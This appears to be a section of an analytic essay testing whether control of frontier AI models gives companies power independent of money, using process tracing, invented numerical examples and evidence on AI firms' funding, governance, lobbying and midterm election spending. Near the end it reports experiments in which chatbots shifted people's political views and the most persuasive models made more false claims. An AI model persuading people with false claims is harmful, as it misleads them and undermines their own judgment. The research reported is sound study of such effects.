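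*A Hard Unsolved Problem?* (King 2010) gives an example with the same structure as the AI case. Researchers who ask whether democracy prevents civil war must control for national income, because income affects whether a country becomes democratic, but they must also not control for it, because democracy affects income. Running the analysis both ways does not help, since the truth may lie outside the range of the two answers. King concludes that no statistical method fixes the problem and that better data collection usually cannot avoid it.

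A partial remedy is to separate the resources a company had before its first frontier model from those it gained later. The investigator records the company's earlier resources, including money, lobbyists, government contracts and public standing. She matches it with companies that had about the same resources at that date, then compares how much influence each gained afterwards. Anything the company acquired later counts as a possible result of AI control. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, warn that measuring people before an experiment can change how they react to it. That problem doesn't arise here, because reading a company's old accounts can't affect what it has already done.

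She can also check whether the companies were well matched. In *The Future Strikes Back*, Elwert and Pfeffer use future treatments to detect hidden bias, because a cause cannot come after its effect. If companies that later built frontier models were already winning more disputes than their matches before they built them, something other than the model explains at least part of their success.

Using dates to tell whether money or AI control came first is also difficult. Investors may give a start-up billions because they expect it to build a frontier model, so some of the money that arrives before the model already results from expected AI control. Each later model also needs new money, which the previous model helped to raise, so King's circle repeats.

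More seriously, dating can show that a company gained influence after it acquired AI control, but not whether that influence came from spending the wealth that control produced. The independence hypothesis concerns the effect of AI control on influence when wealth is held constant. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, call this a controlled direct effect and describe a way to estimate it without the usual bias under certain conditions. One condition is good data on whatever affects both wealth and influence, which a handful of AI holders is unlikely to provide.

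### A comparison with invented numbers

Even a well-matched comparison would be limited by the small number of cases. In a hypothetical example, two companies are equally rich before either has a frontier model. Company A then builds one and company B does not. Over the next few years, each has ten policy disputes with governments, and A wins six while B wins four.

The win rates are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the gap, is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10) + (0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 10), or about 0.22. The gap is smaller than that. If both companies had an even chance in every dispute, their records would still differ by two or more wins about half the time.

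The investigator would need about 95 disputes for each company to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if no gap exists. This calculation assumes that the disputes are independent, which is optimistic if the same minister decides several of them. No AI holder is likely to have 95 comparable disputes on record, so statistics of this kind will not answer the question soon.

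### Getting more from a few cases

Process tracing is a way to learn from a single case. The researcher reconstructs how a decision came about and looks for evidence that would be unexpected if the rival explanations were true. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) distinguishes four kinds of test by how much passing or failing each one strengthens or weakens an explanation.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not prove it. Collier's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a murder suspect turns out to have carried a possible weapon. He remains a suspect, but so might anyone else with a weapon. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a hypothesis, while failing one proves little. A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis only slightly more or less plausible, and a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A single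 test that does both is rare in social science, although several weaker tests may do so together.

In the earlier case, a ministry drops a proposed rule after an AI company objects. The explanation that it gave way because it needed the model must pass two hoop tests. The company must have objected before the ministry decided, and the ministry must have lacked an adequate substitute. If officials had already arranged to move to another supplier, the explanation fails. An internal memo in which officials advise giving way because they could not replace the model would be a smoking gun. A meeting between the minister and the company's chief executive the week before is a straw in the wind, because rich companies of every kind get meetings.

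The researcher also has to separate the effects of controlling AI from the effects of money, because a company may use both at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraints on AI and possibly to use their own systems to sway public opinion. It mentions one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. If another rich company could have achieved the same effect by hiring writers, or could have bought the same service from an AI developer, this case is not evidence that AI control is an independent source of power.

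Bayes' rule updates the odds on a hypothesis by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 percent, that the ministry granted a company's request because it depends on the company's frontier model. She then learns that the ministry had refused the same request from an equally rich company without a frontier model, and she judges this refusal twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 3, or 40 percent, so she should still think the hypothesis is more likely false than true.

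A memo that was 20 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false would have raised her odds from 1:3 to 20:3, or about 87 percent. Several weaker pieces of evidence can together have the same effect, but only if they are separate, so two newspapers quoting the same official count as one piece of evidence.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be open to dispute. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, applied the method to a study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites. They accept that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but argue that writing them down shows where scholars disagree. Here, a reader who started at even odds would reach 67 percent on the same evidence that left the investigator at 40 percent, and both would know they disagreed about the starting point. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal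 Achievement*, reports a colleague's remark that researchers had to make these judgments anyway.

### The six tests

Five of the tests below come from the five criteria. The test of access comes from the amplifier hypothesis, which predicts that people who already have wealth or rank will get AI first. Fixing the predictions in advance guards against the evasion Vidal criticized in Mann.

The test of origin can count against the amplifier hypothesis but not the capital hypothesis, which also allows for newcomers. The test of means is the closest to a hoop test, because the independence hypothesis fails by definition if money or another existing source of power explains all the influence. A clear win over a government that was stronger in every other respect would come closest to a smoking gun.

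| Test | Independence predicts | Capital predicts | Amplifier predicts | Result against independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Some AI holders began without wealth, force, office or a following | Newcomers rise when investors back them, as in other industries | Established powers hold nearly all frontier models | Every AI holder was already powerful before its first frontier model |
| Means | AI holders win concessions that equally rich companies cannot | Equal money wins about equal concessions | Influence follows the position a holder had before AI | Equally rich companies without a frontier model do just as well |
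| Conflict | AI holders sometimes defeat governments that truly oppose them | AI holders win about as often as other rich suppliers | The side that was stronger before AI wins | AI holders give way whenever a government insists |
| Access | Holders' own choices decide who gets the best models, even against wealth and rank | Access follows ability to pay | Access follows existing wealth, rank and state power | Wealth and rank fully predict who gets access and on what terms |
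| Persistence | Others can match AI holders only by becoming AI holders themselves | Any lead lasts until well-funded rivals catch up | Established powers soon acquire equal models | Ordinary organizations soon run nearly equal models without an AI holder's consent |
| Reach | AI ties form a pattern that markets, states, armies and faiths do not explain | AI ties follow trade and investment | AI ties follow existing alliances and hierarchies | AI ties coincide with existing networks |

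## Whether frontier AI has raised organizations that began without wealth, force or legitimacy

Two of the three companies with the strongest public models are newcomers. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, which counts against the strict amplifier hypothesis. But existing wealth can fund a new company, and the test of origin is whether any organization reached the frontier without it.

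### Four companies at their founding

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2015, US | 2021, US | 2023, China | April 2023, France |
| Money before its first notable model | At most about $130 million in donations | Roughly $1 billion from investors | A hedge fund's profits and chips | €105 million from investors |
| State ties at founding | None formal | None formal | None formal | A former minister as adviser, a state bank as investor |
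| First notable model | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude, March 2023 | V3, December 2024 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
| First sign of political standing | White House meeting and Senate testimony, May 2023 | White House meeting, May 2023 | Meeting with China's premier, January 2025 | French position on the EU's AI Act, November 2023 |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory whose backers said they had committed $1 billion, although most of that never arrived. They included Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, and Sam Altman, who then ran Silicon Valley's best-known start-up incubator. OpenAI had no revenue, but its backers were well connected. Even so, its early record is the best evidence among the four that AI attracts money. It used donations to build GPT-2, one of the most capable language models of its day, and Microsoft invested $1 billion five months later. By March 2026 investors valued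 OpenAI at $852 billion.

Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic. They were not rich by the standards of the industry, so they relied on outside investors. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists among the first of these the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led the opening round of $124 million. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied most of a $580 million round in 2022, a few months before the exchange collapsed in a fraud. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor's guide, puts FTX's stake at roughly 8 percent. FTX's administrators sold most of it in 2024 for a reported $884 million.

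In May 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at a White House meeting on AI. Anthropic had almost no revenue and would not release Claude 3, its first model to rival the best available, for another ten months. It had not yet clearly reached the frontier, so control of a leading model cannot explain the invitation. Possible explanations include its investors' money, its founders' reputation among researchers, and the expectation that it would succeed.

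DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, already had money of his own and had co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded with machine learning. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. In January 2025, DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, released R1, a model that matched one of OpenAI's best on several math and coding tests. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release and Xi Jinping a month later. He had previously been little known outside Chinese finance and AI research. High-Flyer was already successful before 2025, so its wealth alone doesn't explain why the country's leaders met him then.

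Of the four, only Mistral's first sign of standing involves a policy and not just a meeting. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, a position Mistral had lobbied for. The final law kept such rules but exempted open models from some of them. When the three governments took this position, Mistral had released one small model, well short of the frontier. But Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder, and the French government wanted a national champion. Political power explains this partial success better than AI control does.

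None of the four started without wealth. OpenAI had rich patrons, Liang had a hedge fund, and the founders of Anthropic and Mistral had investors. Anthropic's founders also brought their own experience of training large models, including GPT-3, at OpenAI, and Mistral's founders had similar experience from Google DeepMind and Meta. Neither group owned a frontier model when it started, but both had worked at organizations that were building them.

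A defender of the capital hypothesis would recognize this pattern from the semiconductor industry. In 1957, eight engineers left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, because they knew how to make silicon chips and no longer wanted to work for him. They had little money, so they founded Fairchild Semiconductor with about $1.4 million from a camera company. Skilled employees have been leaving to start rivals with borrowed money ever since, but people have not taken this as evidence that control of transistors is a fifth source of social power.

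### Organizations that began rich

OpenAI was the first to turn a large language model into a mass product, which suggests that money alone does not decide who leads in frontier AI. If it did, the richest entrants should have reached the frontier first and stayed there. Google is at the frontier now, but it had a long research record as well as money. It bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and its staff published the design behind today's language models in 2017.

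Meta had comparable revenue and its own research laboratory. In June 2025, after a disappointing model release, it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI laboratory. Eighteen months later, Meta's models were still not among the strongest. Apple, which has always been richer than OpenAI or Anthropic, agreed in January 2026 to base its models on Google's.

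xAI, one of the richest entrants in the field, came closest to buying a place at the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 led several benchmarks, but it did not keep that lead. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then absorbed xAI. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). For $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX now rents the computers of xAI's first large data centre to Anthropic, which began with $124 million.

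Gulf states have tried both building AI models and buying stakes in AI companies. A government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released the Falcon models in 2023, and one of them briefly topped a ranking of open-weight models, though GPT-4 was clearly better. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought one in Anthropic in 2025. The stakes give the funds a share of the profits, but neither fund decides how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models or who may use them.

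Well-funded start-ups failed as well. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and was one of seven companies that gave the White House voluntary safety commitments the next month. By March 2024 Microsoft had hired most of its staff. Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a package of more than $500 million in late 2023. It never came near the frontier, and the Canadian company Cohere has since bought it, according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Inflection's case fits poorly with the independence hypothesis, because the company joined Google and OpenAI at the White House without having led the field.

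EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online in 2020, did start with almost nothing. It trained language models on donated computing power and gave them away. Its largest, released in 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 two years earlier. The group influenced other researchers but never reached the frontier, and no government needed its permission to act. Among these cases, every organization that reached the frontier had at least tens of millions of dollars in backing, and by 2023 getting there cost far more.

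Money was therefore necessary but not sufficient. This is weaker evidence against the capital hypothesis than it seems, because rich companies often fail in new markets. Amazon spent heavily on a smartphone that hardly anyone bought, and people concluded that Amazon had made a bad phone. Meta's difficulties would be evidence that AI control is an independent source of power only if no competent management could have bought what Meta lacked.

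Anthropic's accounts offer a rough check on how scarce the necessary money was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, Anthropic reached the frontier using about $10 billion of its investors' money, net of what it earned. Meta paid more than that for its stake in Scale AI. Many governments and perhaps a hundred companies could have spent $10 billion, but very few of them have a frontier model.

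The figure makes Anthropic look better than it should, however, because other companies paid for most of the data centres and chips it uses. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of these arrangements. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in Anthropic's notes. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, and the 9 percent interest is added to the debt. In effect, Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent. Few customers get such terms, and Anthropic got them in March 2026, when it already had a leading model.

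### What the backers received

Investors usually expect some control in return for their money. The camera company that backed Fairchild Semiconductor had an option to buy the whole firm for $3 million, and used it two years later. Anthropic's backers invested far more money and accepted much less control.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, describes how voting power is divided. One special share, which carries no right to profits, gives the company's seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mostly hold non-voting stock.

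The founders' share does not depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they would keep their majority even if they gave away 98 percent of their stock. The share lapses only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. According to the filing, buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

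Anthropic's terms are at the generous end of a general trend, since founders of successful companies in many industries now keep the votes. Lichtenberg also reports that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. This weakens the argument that AI control is now scarcer than money and lets those who have it dictate terms to those with money.

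The cloud companies also found other ways to be paid. Amazon and Google are expected to own more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock between them after the listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Anthropic must also pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Amazon had invested $18 billion by the time of the filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026), so Anthropic has promised to spend about six times that amount with Amazon. Only part of the $110 billion will be profit, because Amazon will have to build and power the data centres.

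These companies also sell Anthropic's models, and their online marketplaces accounted for 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. By Emerson's measure, Anthropic's heavy dependence on Amazon and Google gives them considerable power over it, even though they have no ordinary votes. The two companies also depend on Anthropic, because their shares in it would lose value if they denied it chips.

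Some of Google's and Amazon's money arrives only after Anthropic succeeds. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's further payments depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up. The early rounds of 2021 and 2022 paid for people and a plan, but the later, much larger sums are largely a result of Anthropic having a model that customers want.

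The fortunes of Anthropic's founders also resulted from frontier AI. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $18 billion at $74 a share, the midpoint of the price range that Anthropic gave in November. Each has promised to give away 80 percent.

Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 shows how little formal rights can matter. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board that dismissed him. It offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept, and Altman was back within five days. The threat was credible only because Microsoft had chips and money and the staff could have taken much of OpenAI's knowledge with them.

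### Public standing

A company may begin without wealth and still have moral standing, which is a form of ideological power. OpenAI was founded as a charity for the benefit of humanity, and Anthropic presented itself from the start as the company that took safety seriously. Mistral appeals to openness and to Europe's wish to rely less on American companies. When a July 2026 report criticized AI companies for retreating from their safety pledges, Mistral replied that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe was itself a risk (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

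Anthropic's critics think its reputation has been worth a great deal. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced a public statement against the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. Within a week it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

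Some signatories run companies in the same industry, and people who choose to sign a statement are not a sample of the public. Still, Anthropic's own filing supports part of the charge. Nolan reports that the company warns investors in the filing that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt it was falling short of that mission. If so, Anthropic recruited scarce researchers partly with an ideal. That makes it a poor example of an organization that rose without legitimacy, and the critics who most fear its power have given a good reason to trace some of that power to a source already on Mann's list.

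The general public is less impressed. In a 2025 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 31 percent of Americans said they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent in 2023. The question covered all businesses, so trust in AI developers could be higher or lower. But it is hard to argue from such numbers that popular devotion gained these companies access to the White House.

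If their influence came mainly from their standing, it should shrink as their standing does. The listing went ahead the day after the statement and raised more than $81 billion, the most any listing has raised. This shows only that the criticism did not deter investors, who were buying a share of future profits and many of whom may fully agree with it. The reactions of officials, employees and customers would be better evidence, but these groups have had less than three weeks to respond.

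### A seat at the G7

In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders at their summit in Evian, France, as Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) reports. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that this was only the second time in the group's 52 years that leaders had held a formal summit session with private executives. President Macron invited Altman personally. A commentary from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, to which Kirton also belongs, calls the executives "courted guests" of a forum that had recently treated them as subjects of regulation.

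The earlier session weakens the case that AI was special. In 2011, G8 leaders met the heads of internet companies at Deauville, also at the invitation of a French president. None of those guests had a frontier model, so controlling a fashionable and poorly understood technology seems to have been enough to get them invited.

The guest list weakens it further. Chan lists the heads of six smaller companies who were also due to attend, including those of Mistral, Cohere, Japan's Sakana AI and Italy's Domyn. None of the six companies had a model that rivaled those of the three leaders. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that every member country had an AI company at the meeting, and reads this as a sign that the other members wanted to depend less on the United States. For the smaller companies, then, nationality mattered more than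 model quality.

Kirton gives a reason for the session that does involve AI control. He writes that Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked all the G7 leaders by exposing how vulnerable their computer systems were. If he is right, a company founded five years earlier put a subject on the agenda of seven governments by building a model, and an equally rich oil company could not have done the same by lobbying. But Kirton wrote before the session and cites no leader's account of why it was scheduled. His explanation is plausible, though a record of the French government's planning would be much better evidence.

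The AI executives' invitation to the G7 session shows only that the leaders wanted to hear from them. In his column for The Star, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, the management writer Gautam Mukunda says the executives "were treated like peers", but concedes that they were there because the leaders had chosen to invite them. Five days before the session, Anthropic had complied with an American government order to suspend two of its models, while no G7 leader was taking comparable orders from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

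### Whether influence or money came first

A supporter of independence can point out that influence came well before profit. Amodei was at the White House in May 2023. Anthropic's operations first brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, when they generated $3.9 billion, according to Nolan. For those three years the company had political standing without having earned any money on balance. (Its headline losses are a bad guide here. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge.)

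A company can spend an investor's money as easily as its own profits, which weakens this argument. Anthropic had raised roughly $1 billion before that first White House meeting, and OpenAI had billions from Microsoft before Altman testified to the Senate. In all four histories, large sums came before the first sign of political standing, which is enough to keep the capital hypothesis plausible.

The supporter can reply that the money was an effect of expected AI control, which is probably true of most of what arrived after 2022. But expectations can bring political standing even when the technology doesn't work. Theranos raised more than $700 million for blood-testing machines that could not do what it said they could. Two former secretaries of state sat on its board, and Vice President Biden toured its laboratory in 2015. A White House invitation to a promising AI company is therefore weak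 evidence of AI's power.

DeepSeek is a somewhat better case, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, got an audience with China's leaders only when its R1 model appeared, although his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had been rich for years. Yet the same leaders regularly summon the heads of successful battery, car and phone companies, and a summons from Xi Jinping is stronger evidence of the party's power than of Liang's.

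A clear case of frontier AI raising such an organization would need founders with no rich patrons, no government post and no large following. They would have to build a frontier model with no more money than an ordinary business could borrow. Then, before investors made the founders rich, a government would have to change a decision because it needed the model. No organization has met all of these conditions. EleutherAI meets the first but none of the others. OpenAI built GPT-2 cheaply enough, but it had billionaire patrons and no government needed the model. The rising cost of training makes a future case less likely, unless someone finds a much cheaper way to reach the frontier.

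## Whether AI companies' influence comes from AI or from money

Any rich company can pay for lobbyists, campaign advertising and gifts to politicians. An investigator applying the test of means first has to know how much of AI companies' influence comes from such spending. The best recent evidence comes from the November 2026 midterm elections for the US Congress.

### How much AI money went into the midterms

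*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to friendly political groups before the vote. The recipients included super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a much lower figure, $72.3 million, for spending by AI-focused super PACs by November 6, based on a tracker kept by Transformer, a publication about AI.

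The higher figure measures donations and the lower one measures spending on federal races. White's *Tech Influence Watch* warns against adding such totals together because they show the same money at different stages. Much of the $180 million never reached a race. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit called Public First Action but barred it from using the company's donations on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network, still had just over $20 million after the vote (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Federal totals also leave out the money AI groups spent on state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

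The $72.3 million is probably too low. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses filings up to November 11, finds that groups favouring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them. Transformer's total for that side is also $27.9 million, so it seems to omit the $8.2 million. Adding that to the $72.3 million gives $80.5 million, close to the $79 million in White's tracker for 68 House and Senate seats. Either way, AI groups supplied only about 2 percent of the roughly $4 billion that outside groups spent on the races in PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026).

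### What the money bought

AI companies and their backers paid for both sides of the argument over regulation.

| Groups | Main backers | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
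| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Stronger safeguards | Its four best-known Democrats won; four of its five best-known Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making the industry's money a liability | Every politician they opposed lost |

Gage counts the last of these results as 11 wins out of 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets, nine of them Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night and won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over data centers. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Public First's record suggests that the wave mattered more, since the network wanted the same safeguards from both parties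 and did well with only one.

The share of spending that backed winners is also a misleading measure of influence. In the general election it was 69 percent for the groups favouring lighter AI regulation and 44 percent for all outside groups, but Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Just before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Like Dahl's chameleon senator, a group that backs candidates who are sure to win will have an excellent record without influencing the result.

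The networks fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept an opponent out of Congress but did not obviously change how the district's representative will vote. The attack may also have frightened other legislators, an effect that would not show up in a count of wins. Still, in October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

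At least some of the advertising had nothing to do with AI, and an oil company could have bought the same ads. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad said a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network supported both candidates.

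The industry did even worse in local votes on data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 41 measures were on the ballot and that voters went against the industry in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several towns there banned large data centers. *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026) also reports a single win for the industry, which Gage places in Harwood, North Dakota. These towns are not representative of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized. But the opposition was serious well before November. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year.

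These defeats count against the idea that AI companies can get whatever they want. They are weaker evidence against the independence hypothesis, because the towns were voting on land, water and electricity. The towns that refused data centers gave up some tax revenue, but their residents could still use the models, and nobody threatened to cut off their access.

### A comparison with cryptocurrency

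The cryptocurrency industry is a good comparison because it had plenty of money but no frontier AI model. Its main super PAC network, Fairshake, claimed that 91 percent of the candidates it backed in 2024 had won, and took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Leading the Future copied its approach of building a large fund, punishing critics and rewarding allies in both parties.

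The crypto and AI networks both did badly in the 2026 midterms. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), written the morning after the vote, reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had won only three of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. These results give no indication that political spending by AI companies is more effective than the same amount spent by crypto exchanges.

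The crypto industry has done better in Congress than the AI industry. In July 2025 it won the GENIUS Act, a federal framework for stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar. Several large technology companies had wanted a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but that same month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The AI request was harder to grant because the states had more to lose from it, and the president's family had crypto businesses of its own. But crypto donors had already spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, while Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025. Under the capital hypothesis, the industry that had spent more should get more.

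AI companies are still asking for national rules that would override state ones. An attempt to put such a provision into the annual defence bill failed in December 2025. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In July 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) still described a single national framework as the industry's central demand, and Leading the Future was still campaigning for one in November. Recording the Senate vote against the ten-year ban as a loss for "the AI industry" would oversimplify, because Anthropic, one of the industry's leading companies, had opposed the ban.

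Lobbying on AI has grown quickly from a low base. OpenSecrets, which compiles American lobbying disclosures, counted 648 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to slightly more than OpenAI's. Meta, whose models are weaker, spent over $26 million in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had as much influence as Meta while spending about a ninth as much on lobbying, their better models might explain it, but nobody has made that comparison properly. Corporate political spending has also increased well beyond AI. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that corporations had put $517 million into the midterms months before the vote, already 12 percent more than in the whole 2024 cycle.

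So far, the evidence on spending fits the hypothesis that AI companies' influence comes from money. If controlling a frontier model adds to that influence, AI companies should be able to do things that a crypto exchange with the same budget cannot. There are four main candidates for such abilities, and for each one it matters whether a company could influence a decision or has actually changed one.

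### Withdrawing a service that others depend on

If a company can cut off a customer, the customer may avoid offending it for fear of losing access, even if the company never makes a threat. By Emerson's measure, this fear is weaker when better substitutes are available.

Italy provided an early natural experiment. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. In the economists' later analysis of over 36,000 programmers, the effects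 were less dramatic and varied with experience. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. People work with AI far more in 2026, so losing it would presumably disrupt their work more now. The Italian case mainly shows that heavy use of AI does not prove dependence on it, so dependence has to be measured.

Companies sometimes withdraw access for strategic reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf found some capacity through other suppliers and offered its customers a discount on a Google model. It struggled for a few weeks but did not have to concede anything to Anthropic.

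Two months later, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI backed down even though the users depended on the model, because it also depended on them. It later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Software companies can do the same thing without a frontier model. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a major Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner lost access to its email and data, went to court in Delhi, and had its services back within about a week.

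Apart from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, it is hard to find a documented case in which a government had to choose between keeping a policy and keeping access to a model. AI companies' ability to withdraw access is well established, but there is little evidence that any of them has used it to change a public decision.

### Shaping beliefs through a model's answers

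A chatbot can change what people believe through its arguments or, less visibly, through which facts it includes. The company that controls the model can alter its answers for every user at once.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. In them, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and moved ratings by about 9 points on average, or about 16 with the most persuasive combination of methods. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better, although the models that persuaded most also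 made more false claims.

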